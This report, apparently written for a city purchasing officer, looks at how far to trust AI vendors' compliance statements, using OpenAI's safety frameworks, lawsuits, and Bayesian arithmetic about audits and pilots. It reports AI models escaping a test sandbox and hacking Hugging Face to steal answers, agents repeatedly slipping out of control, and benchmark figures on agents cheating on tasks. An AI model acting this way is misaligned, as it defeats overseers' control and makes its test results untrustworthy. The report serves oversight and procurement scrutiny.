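*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, listed what each risk level would trigger. According to the post, High cyber capability would "probably" require safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used a model on a large scale internally. It was written ten months before anyone had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex, so its reading is useful evidence for the Midas Project's position. The word "probably" also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the wording is ambiguous. Nathan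 Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said publicly in February that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and the company admitted in the card that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The other evidence in the card is mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave the model a set of challenges that required planning multi-stage attacks, and it solved none. But the model passed 80% of OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

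OpenAI also used two standards of proof in the same card. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. It doesn't seem to have had them, since it described its internal monitoring as inadequate for a full report on safeguards against these risks.

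This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because a court might accept its reading. Months earlier, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) had argued that the framework guaranteed no risk mitigation practices at all. If that is right, there was little for OpenAI to break. OpenAI also deserves some credit for explaining its interpretation in public, which gave its critics much of their material. But it clarified the promise in the document released with the first model the promise might have covered. Readers should give the next promise of this kind less weight until OpenAI has settled the wording before a launch.

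### A promise to halt development

Autonomy became an issue again in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model repository, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was unreleased. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asks where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The incident makes the February exemption hard to apply to the newer models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a different model.

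Several critics thought the models had also reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading of this definition covered the July attack, but he acknowledged that the flaws involved might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was still reviewing the incident.

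In August, OpenAI declared that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

"Some internal work" sounds like less than "further development". But the promise lasts only until OpenAI specifies what safeguards would be adequate, so a pause of a few weeks could be enough to keep it. To judge whether OpenAI kept the promise, an outsider would need the date Astra reached the threshold, a list of the work that stopped, and the date OpenAI settled the new standards. A company that wants credit for keeping such a promise can publish all three without helping an attacker.

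### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, about the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework covers four kinds of risk and describes tiers from 1 to 3 for most of them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not assigned a tier to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, its major releases since May. Their system cards had no sections on the four kinds of risk. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

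OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

The wording of the two frameworks shows where that reply works and where it doesn't.

| Risk | In the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
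|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | High and Critical, with nearly the same definitions as Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers, mainly about biological and chemical threats | A category for biological and chemical risks |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory | None |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory except on AI that improves itself | A category for self-improvement only |

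The missing tier hardly matters for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and a reader who compares the definitions can work out that this means Tier 3. OpenAI could not have assigned a tier for manipulation, because it hasn't defined any.

However, a reader can't work out the tier for loss of control from the Preparedness Framework, which has no general category for models that evade human control. The Hugging Face incident had just made that risk vivid.

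OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and never promised to publish the tier itself, so the accusation is weaker than it first sounds. But OpenAI also wrote that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. SB 53 separately requires a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of models evading control. The tier number therefore matters less than where OpenAI published its assessment of loss of control for these three releases, and a general statement of confidence doesn't provide that information.

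The two documents also differ in legal weight. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that SB 53 obliges it to follow. In that document, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It promises to halt development only in the Preparedness Framework, so breaking that promise might not violate the framework that the law enforces, though lying about it could still be illegal. An officer who finds a strong promise in one of a vendor's policies should check that the contract refers to the same policy.

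### What California's attorney general has done

In February, a representative of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that the office couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The office became more open after the Hugging Face attack. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* dates the start of a formal investigation into the attack to September. At the end of that month, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

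California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint's introduction discusses OpenAI's testing of experimental models and doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers. The Midas Project's two accusations don't seem to have led to any public enforcement action under SB 53.

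The lawsuit still concerns the gap between OpenAI's statements and its conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

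*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) includes OpenAI's response to the suit. A spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The state still has to prove its allegations about what OpenAI knew and when.

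Readers can compare OpenAI's statements with its record without waiting for the court. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that its "environments are continuously monitored" and that models run "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning in isolation and with limited outgoing connections. Less than two months later, its agents got out of their sandbox and attacked another company.

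Both sentences may have been true when OpenAI wrote them, since there was a sandbox and there was monitoring. The passage is mainly about protecting models from theft. The two sentences describe safeguards that exist but don't indicate how well they work. Readers would have learned more from a promise that staff will get an alert within an hour if an agent reaches the open internet, and the events of July would have tested that promise.

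The city's vendor may similarly write "we continuously monitor the assistant's answers". The officer can ask for the last five errors the monitoring caught and the last five that residents reported first. If the second list is much easier to compile than the first, the monitoring probably isn't catching much.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

One company's disputes may not be typical. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight voluntary commitments. Fifteen of the companies had made these commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on limitations.

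The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each against evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nine others scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple scored 13%. The average was 53%.

These percentages count only promises for which the researchers found enough evidence in the company's own publications, so they leave out any that it kept in private. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. A company that guards its weights well but tells nobody scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Since companies have a security reason to say little about their defences, the true rate of compliance could be far higher.

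Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. They argue that companies that make public promises should also show publicly how they keep them, and they note that at least one company had documented each of the security measures. That is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but a missing document still doesn't show that a company broke its promise. New York's missing hiring audits present the same difficulty.

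The scores can also be too generous. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies got the points without making any models that produce sound or images. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers chose to credit a constructive step even where a company's other behaviour contradicted it.

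The wording of the promises made them hard to assess. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions before discussing them. They had no stake in the answer, so a company and its critics may also disagree in good faith about whether it has kept a vague promise.

OpenAI's first place in the study is compatible with its troubles in 2026, because the study ended before those events and rewarded companies for publishing a lot. Publishing a lot also gives watchdogs more to check, so it would be much harder to catch a company that publishes less, such as Apple, breaking a promise.

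### Promises that get weaker

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) describes an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The finding fits the changes at xAI and Anthropic described earlier, although Anthropic explained its change at length.

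Weakened wording is easier to detect than a broken promise. Anyone who has saved both versions of a statement can compare them, while checking whether a company kept its promise depends on what it discloses about its practice. But comparing the wording can't show whether the practice changed. A company may continue outside testing in private after deleting its promise to do so, or stop testing without changing the statement.

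The change still matters to a buyer, because the company has given up an obligation that others could have held it to. The company may have a good reason, for example if a test it promised to run has become useless. The officer can save a copy of the vendor's policies on the day of signing and use the contract to require the vendor to announce and explain any change.

### What the models do when someone measures them

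Keeping promises helps the city only if it leads to a better product, so the officer also needs to look at how the product behaves. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes results on how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
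| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI, the company facing the lawsuit, made GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least. This doesn't refute Bonta's case, which is about experimental models that OpenAI was testing in July, before GPT-6.2 Astra. But it does show that a company's legal troubles can be a poor guide to how its products behave.

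The two Google models are the most instructive because one cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. An officer's conclusions about Google's honesty or paperwork apply equally to both, so they can't explain the difference. A vendor that says its assistant runs on "Google's AI" has left out the most important information here, which is the specific model.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in peralice's small experiment, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios. The tracker is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often one will cheat in the city's offices. Even an agent that never cheats on a programming task can get the income limits wrong.

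### Does better documentation go with better behaviour?

No published study seems to have tested whether AI companies with better documentation have better-behaved models. In the figures above, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 83%, 80% and 77% in the White House study, and their newest models in the table cheated in 0.8%, 4.1% and 8.0% of runs. The companies with higher scores had models that cheated less, but three companies are too few to establish a relationship.

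Three companies would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The White House scores are also based on what companies had published by the end of 2024, about two years before Gray Swan's tests. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google, the order stays the same, but the small gap between 80% and 77% would have to explain an increase in cheating from 4.1% to 62.8%.

A proper study would score the documentation of several dozen individual models at launch, then have someone who hadn't seen the scores measure how the models behave. It would also adjust for each model's general ability and for its developer, since a large company can afford both good writers and good engineers. The closest existing evidence is from medical AI, where devices with a reported clinical study had fewer recalls, though the link weakened in one study once researchers adjusted for device type.

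Without such a study, the officer shouldn't assume that good documentation indicates good behaviour, or that it is irrelevant. Its more certain use is in helping the city check the assistant. If a vendor names its model and version, the officer can look up that model in a tracker like Gray Swan's. If a vendor publishes its error rate for housing questions, the city can test that figure. If the vendor reports 4% and a trial on the live assistant finds 12%, the city has evidence that the assistant makes more errors than reported, and reason to doubt the vendor's other figures.

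## Turn the evidence into a probability

The officer now has several kinds of evidence about the assistant and has to make one decision. They can apply the likelihood ratio for each piece in turn, using the updated belief as the starting point for the next piece.

### The city's purchase, step by step

Every percentage in this calculation is an assumption. The routine declaration left 570 acceptable and 360 unacceptable assistants, which raised the officer's belief that the assistant was acceptable from 60% to 61%.

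Suppose the vendor's file contains no test report. If reports are missing for 20% of acceptable assistants and 60% of unacceptable ones, then 114 acceptable and 216 unacceptable assistants have no report. Since 114 of these 330 are acceptable, the probability that the vendor's assistant is acceptable falls to about 35%.

Suppose the vendor does supply a test report, and a second tester has checked the results. If 95% of acceptable assistants and 30% of unacceptable ones would pass, about 542 acceptable and 108 unacceptable assistants remain, so the probability that the vendor's assistant is acceptable rises to about 83%.

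| Evidence | Share of acceptable assistants | Share of unacceptable assistants | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine declaration | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 61% |
| Then: no test report | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 35% |
| Or: passes a rechecked test | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 83% |
| Or: fails a rechecked test | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 10% |

People tend to misjudge how far evidence should move a probability when they go by feel. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed participants a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it probably came from. Participants treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and reacted too little to strong evidence. The same pattern appeared among basketball fans predicting a game, and in betting and financial markets.

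In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people overreact to evidence that points the right way less than 64% of the time, a ratio of about 1.8 (0.64 ÷ 0.36), and underreact to stronger evidence. An officer going by feel would therefore probably make too much of the declaration and too little of the rechecked test. Participants who could buy evidence also bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones, and a city that asks for ten certificates and no trial may be making the same mistake.

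### Ratios from factories and websites

Nobody has measured these ratios for benefits assistants, but the Gujarat audits and the TRUSTe seal give some idea of realistic values.

Under Gujarat's old audit system, engineers found 55.7% of readings within the limit, so 44.3% were over it. Auditors passed an extra 28.8% of readings that should have failed. If they never failed a clean reading, the ratio for a pass is

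P(pass | over the limit) = 28.8 ÷ 44.3 ≈ 0.65

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5

Under the new system, 38.5% of readings were over the limit and only 5.4% of all readings were false passes, which gives a ratio of about 7. These ratios assume that auditors passed every clean reading. If auditors wrongly failed 5% of clean readings, more of the recorded passes must have been false, and the ratios drop to about 1.3 and 4.3.

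A seal can also have a ratio below 1. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found TRUSTe's seal on 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) and 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 0.45.

| Seal or audit | Ratio | What 61% would become |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe's seal | 0.45 | 41% |
| Gujarat, old system, particulates only | 1.13 | 64% |
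| Gujarat, old system, all pollutants | 1.5 | 71% |
| Better Business Bureau's privacy seal | 2.4 | 79% |
| Gujarat, new system, all pollutants | 7 | 92% |

The Better Business Bureau's ratio is based on only three untrustworthy sites that held its seal, and four more such sites would have lowered it to about 1.

The officer can't simply apply a row of this table to an AI certificate. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and their auditors compared a single physical quantity with a fixed limit. A ratio also depends on who applies for the seal, which can change. According to Edelman, none of the 28 sites that held TRUSTe's seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites eight years later. However, he had to judge past members by their current behaviour. TRUSTe (2006) disputed his conclusion and said 12% of applicants failed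 to earn its certification. That figure doesn't resolve the dispute, because the ratio depends on which applicants failed.

Calculating a ratio for AI would require the documents for many assistants and a later measurement of how well each one worked. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about a deployed system's use and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. The usual substitute is to ask experts, but participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that this is expensive and that few people know both AI development and the relevant field of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating expert estimates as degrees of belief and updating them as test results come in. The officer's 60% is a guess of this kind, and the city should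 replace it once it knows how other cities' assistants performed.

### Counting one test three times

Suppose a likelihood ratio of 3.2 seems right for each of the vendor's test report, model card and certificate. Multiplying the odds by all three ratios raises the officer's belief that the assistant is good from 61% to 98%. But if the card quotes the report, and the certifier checked only that the report exists, the city has the results of only one test, and the officer's belief should rise only to 83%. Counting all three would lead the officer to put the chance of a bad assistant at 2% instead of about 17%.

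To avoid this, the officer can ask how likely each new document is given the ones already in the file. If a second test uses fresh questions, 95% of acceptable assistants and 30% of unacceptable ones might again pass, and a pass would raise the officer's belief that the assistant is acceptable from 83% to 94%. If the second tester reuses the vendor's questions, nearly every assistant that passed before will pass again. With pass rates of 98% for acceptable assistants and 90% for unacceptable ones, belief rises only to about 85%.

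People also make the opposite mistake. Piccione and Rubinstein observe in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to see how two weak positive signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence. If five cities each ran their own trial and sent a good report, and each report has a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is about 7.6.

Engineers face the same problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats confidence in a claim as a subjective probability. In one example, two lines of evidence each give 49% confidence in the same claim. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%, which leaves 74% confidence. If they overlap completely, confidence stays at 49%, and if each covers only what the other misses, it rises to 98%.

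Confidence in a claim falls when it depends on several things being true. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), in which a developer claims it would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This claim depends on three others, one of which is that monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. With 90% confidence in each of the three, confidence in the developer's claim is 73% if they are independent and could be as low as 70% if they are not.

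It is easy to miss an assumption that two pieces of evidence share. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety system backed by both testing and a formal check against its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. But an error in the specification could undermine the formal check and also mislead the people judging the test results, and in some cases a wholly favourable second argument lowered confidence overall. In the city's case, two perfect scores might make an officer suspect that the vendor had copied the answer key from the assistant.

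### The base rate and the size of a failure

A product can pass a good test and still probably be bad. If only 20% of the assistants on the market were acceptable, passing the rechecked test would raise the probability that an assistant is acceptable to just 44%. An officer who remembers only that 95% of acceptable assistants pass could easily mistake 95% for that probability.

A high base rate can also outweigh unfavorable evidence. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were less likely to be trustworthy than sites without it, but 94.6% of them were still trustworthy because nearly all websites were.

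Sorting assistants into acceptable and unacceptable also hides how bad the unacceptable ones are. If the city allows 5% wrong answers, an assistant with 6% and one with 30% both count as unacceptable, although the second would do residents far more harm. In Gujarat, pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants while the share of readings within the limit barely changed, so someone who looked only at that share would have missed most of the improvement.

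### How far the answer moves

The officer can change the assumptions one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows the officer's belief after the assistant passes the rechecked test.

| Belief before the test | 10% of bad assistants pass | 30% pass | 60% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 68% | 51% |
| 61% | 94% | 83% | 71% |
| 80% | 97% | 93% | 86% |

The pass rate among acceptable assistants matters much less. Lowering it from 95% to 85% reduces belief only from 83% to 82%. The officer's time is therefore better spent finding out how easily a bad assistant could pass, for instance by giving the same questions to a product the city has already rejected.

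*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) enters each expert estimate as a range instead of a single number. For a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, the average is

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

If the officer thinks that 10% to 70% of bad assistants would pass, with 30% most likely, the average is about 33%. The model then draws values from these ranges many times to get a spread of results. Each draw uses one expert's estimates, so a pessimist's figures are not mixed with other experts' figures.

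Reporting 83.4% would be misleading because the inputs are so rough. "Probably between 70% and 95%, depending mostly on how hard the test is to pass" is more accurate and helps the city decide what to investigate next.

### What a $20,000 pilot is worth

Suppose that deploying an unacceptable assistant would cost the city $500,000, and that a $20,000 pilot catches 80% of such assistants. At a belief of 61%, the chance of a bad assistant is about 39%, so the pilot avoids an expected loss of

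0.387 × 0.80 × $500,000 ≈ $155,000

The pilot will also reject some acceptable assistants. If each is worth $400,000 to the city and the pilot rejects 10% of them, these false alarms cost about $25,000 on average. After paying for the pilot, the city is still about $110,000 better off than if it had deployed the assistant straight away.

Given these stakes and no pilot, the city should deploy only if its belief is above about 56%. The pilot's value depends on how close the city's belief is to that threshold.

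| Belief | Best choice without a pilot | Net gain from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Don't buy | $39,000 |
| 61% | Deploy | $110,000 |
| 83% | Deploy | $13,000 |

If an officer's belief starts above about 91%, even a failed pilot would leave it over 56%, so the result couldn't change the decision and the pilot would be worth nothing. An officer who had reached 98% by counting one test three times would skip a pilot that was worth running. But if the pilot largely repeats the rechecked test, and so catches only half of the remaining bad assistants, the gain from running it at a belief of 83% becomes a loss of about $12,000.

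*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the value of perfect information only as an upper limit on what a pilot can be worth. For the city at 61%, that limit is about $194,000, the whole expected loss from a bad assistant. The paper also gives no credit for self-reported evidence that a control works, and credits measured evidence only at the low end of its uncertainty range. If a trial run of the pilot caught 16 of 20 planted faults, the city would assume a catch rate of about 60% rather than the observed 80%, and the avoided loss would fall to $116,000.

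An AI system that succeeds in a pilot may not succeed in full use. In one of Srivastava's invented scenarios, 1% of a system's actions are unsafe, each unsafe action costs $200, and the organisation accepts losses of $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss is $219,000 even without any checks. At 1,644 cases a day, it is $1.2 million, and the organisation has to stop about 75% of the unsafe actions to stay within its limit. Its reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions in them, so they stop only 31% of the total.

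The city also has to be willing to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) advises deciding in advance which results will lead to deployment and which to abandonment, since a pilot without such a rule can become a recurring cost. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation is valuable only when a repair depends on it. In the deployment it examined, the company received findings every two weeks but changed the live system only three times.

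### Do the numbers give guesses false authority?

A critic could object that this arithmetic makes invented percentages look like measurements. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give practitioners trustworthy results. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment.

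Bloomfield and Rushby report that in one such example, the two critics cut confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, and the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Averaging could mislead the city in the same way. If the officer is 95% confident about each of 19 benefits and 5% confident about housing support, the average is still over 90%.

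Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the argument must be sound before anyone calculates a probability. Under their approach, a claim as weak as the one about housing support would stop the assessment until someone fixed the problem. That answers these examples, but it doesn't show that the calculated numbers are accurate, and surveys of practitioners have found little enthusiasm for such numbers.

Both verbal and numerical estimates of probability have misled people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic.

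The best argument for stating a probability is that the decision implies one anyway. With $400,000 to gain and $500,000 to lose, an officer who deploys the assistant without a pilot is acting as if the chance that it is acceptable is above 56%, even if the officer writes only "reasonably confident" in the memo. If the officer writes that 30% of bad assistants would pass the test, a colleague who thinks the figure is 60% can object, and both can see that the probability that the assistant is acceptable would drop from 83% to 71%.

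## How buyers use compliance statements and how to use them better

An officer can estimate a probability from the vendor's documents only if someone at the city reads them before the city signs the contract. Research on how cities buy AI suggests that often no one does.

### Who reads the documents, and when

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven used AI from outside vendors, and five had no capacity to build their own.

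In a full purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals, vendors answer in writing, and a committee scores the answers. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase with ten evaluators. Each gave every vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, and the top three vendors then gave live demonstrations. IT staff usually check security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software.

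These checks assume that software does what its makers programmed it to do, so they don't cover how often an AI system is wrong. One participant's team had recently bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

Staff who did ask for performance figures often couldn't use them. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits the data, and not knowing whether the number was good. By design, the templates that cities borrow leave each city to set its own pass mark.

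The reviews also came too early. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use the system, so reviewers had documents and a sales demonstration but could not test the product. Employees in several cities regretted terms they had negotiated because the problems appeared only after deployment.

### Purchases that skip the review

Johnson and colleagues conclude, based on interviews rather than a count of purchases, that cities acquire most AI without a formal competition. An employee can buy a cheap subscription with a city purchasing card, use a free tool, or accept a donated one. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, and a vendor can add AI features to software the city already uses.

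Cities exempt cheap purchases because they judge risk by price. That works reasonably well for desks, but even a free transcription tool can send residents' private details to its vendor. Cities' rules vary widely. In one city, staff could buy AI tools below a certain price without telling anyone, while another sent even donations through a central review.

New York City still can't list all the AI it uses. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* describes a follow-up audit by the State Comptroller, who found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. A purchasing officer in one department might never see the documents for a tool that another department already uses.

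### How much leverage a city has

Many vendors refused to give cities basic information, often claiming it was their intellectual property. Some wouldn't fill in a standard fact sheet or break down their systems' accuracy by demographic group. One city couldn't reach its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

A city's power to reject a vendor depended partly on its own rules. An IT director whose city required an AI review before purchase rejected a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed the city's standards. Among the better vendors, one was so open about where its autonomous drones performed badly that the city changed its rules to keep them out of those places.

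The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, ended up with mostly large cities, and didn't interview vendors. The study therefore shows that refusals happen, but not how common they are. It also didn't measure how often a document changes which vendor wins, which is what the officer would most like to know.

British evidence shows the same gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024) reports that the think tank analysed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation and concluded that councils still lacked adequate support. Peters's *Call for national AI procurement taskforce* lists the problems the institute found, including confusing guidance and an imbalance between councils and a private sector "often dominated by monopolies". The Local Government Association's guide *Responsibly buying AI* adds that staff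 need more help to question AI companies and to write contract clauses that let them track a product's actual effects.

There is better data on hospitals, though it covers whether they test models more than whether they read compliance statements. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 61% of those using predictive models had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Local checks can matter a great deal. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of health records software, on their own hospital's patients. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and performed much worse than Epic's documentation had indicated.

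### Rules and templates for buyers

Public bodies have written several rules and templates that list what buyers should ask for. None binds an American city buying a benefits assistant, but the officer can copy the useful parts.

| Instrument | Who uses it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo M-25-22 | US federal agencies buying AI | Issued April 2025; M-26-04 adds to it |
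| White House memo M-26-04 | US federal agencies buying language models | Expires December 2027 unless extended |
| GSA's AI clause | Vendors selling language models under GSA contracts | Effective October 19, 2026; formal rulemaking to follow |
| GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet and Vendor Agreement | Cities that choose to | Voluntary |
| EU model contractual clauses | European public buyers that choose to | Voluntary; updated March 2025 |
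| US model card rule for health software | Developers of certified health records software | Ends December 28, 2026 |

The White House budget office, OMB, wrote both memos. M-25-22 covers AI purchases in general, including how agencies can avoid depending on a single vendor. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) is about whether language models are truthful and politically neutral. It requires agencies to request four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to send feedback, which can be a general inbox. The memo sets no minimum result for any test, so a vendor with a mediocre model and a card with little detail could supply all four.

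The memo also lets agencies ask for more, and this longer list is much more useful to the city. It includes the methods and results of bias tests, accuracy on both ambiguous and straightforward questions, and any filters, system prompts or further training that a vendor has added to another company's model. If the city asked for these items, its vendor would have to explain what it built instead of attaching another company's system card. OMB also accepts that resellers may know little about the model and may need its developer's cooperation to learn more.

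The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many federal purchasing contracts, went further this autumn. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated tests of a language model and suspend its use at any time. The vendor must report, within seven calendar days, any change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that vendors have 72 hours to report a material violation, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

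Vendors won changes to the GSA's AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those with major objections to the summer draft. GSA later dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" and asked for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. A single city will also have to bargain with vendors if the federal government has to.

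The templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network of American local governments, come closest to meeting the officer's needs. In the AI FactSheet, a vendor describes how it trained the system, the conditions under which it tested the system, and the results. The Vendor Agreement is an addendum that requires the vendor to plan for incidents, fix them, and let the city monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to pick individual items from these templates. Neither template helps with a piggyback contract or a free tool, where the city usually accepts the existing terms.

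The EU's model clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to hand over the technical documentation, which the AI Act doesn't entitle a city to see. A European city can also use the clauses to write the Act's main duties for high-risk AI into a contract now, without waiting for December 2027.

### The end of health model cards

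The strictest of these disclosure rules is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health records software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 items of information about the tool. The items include who paid for it, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer monitors it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, called model cards, to nutrition labels.

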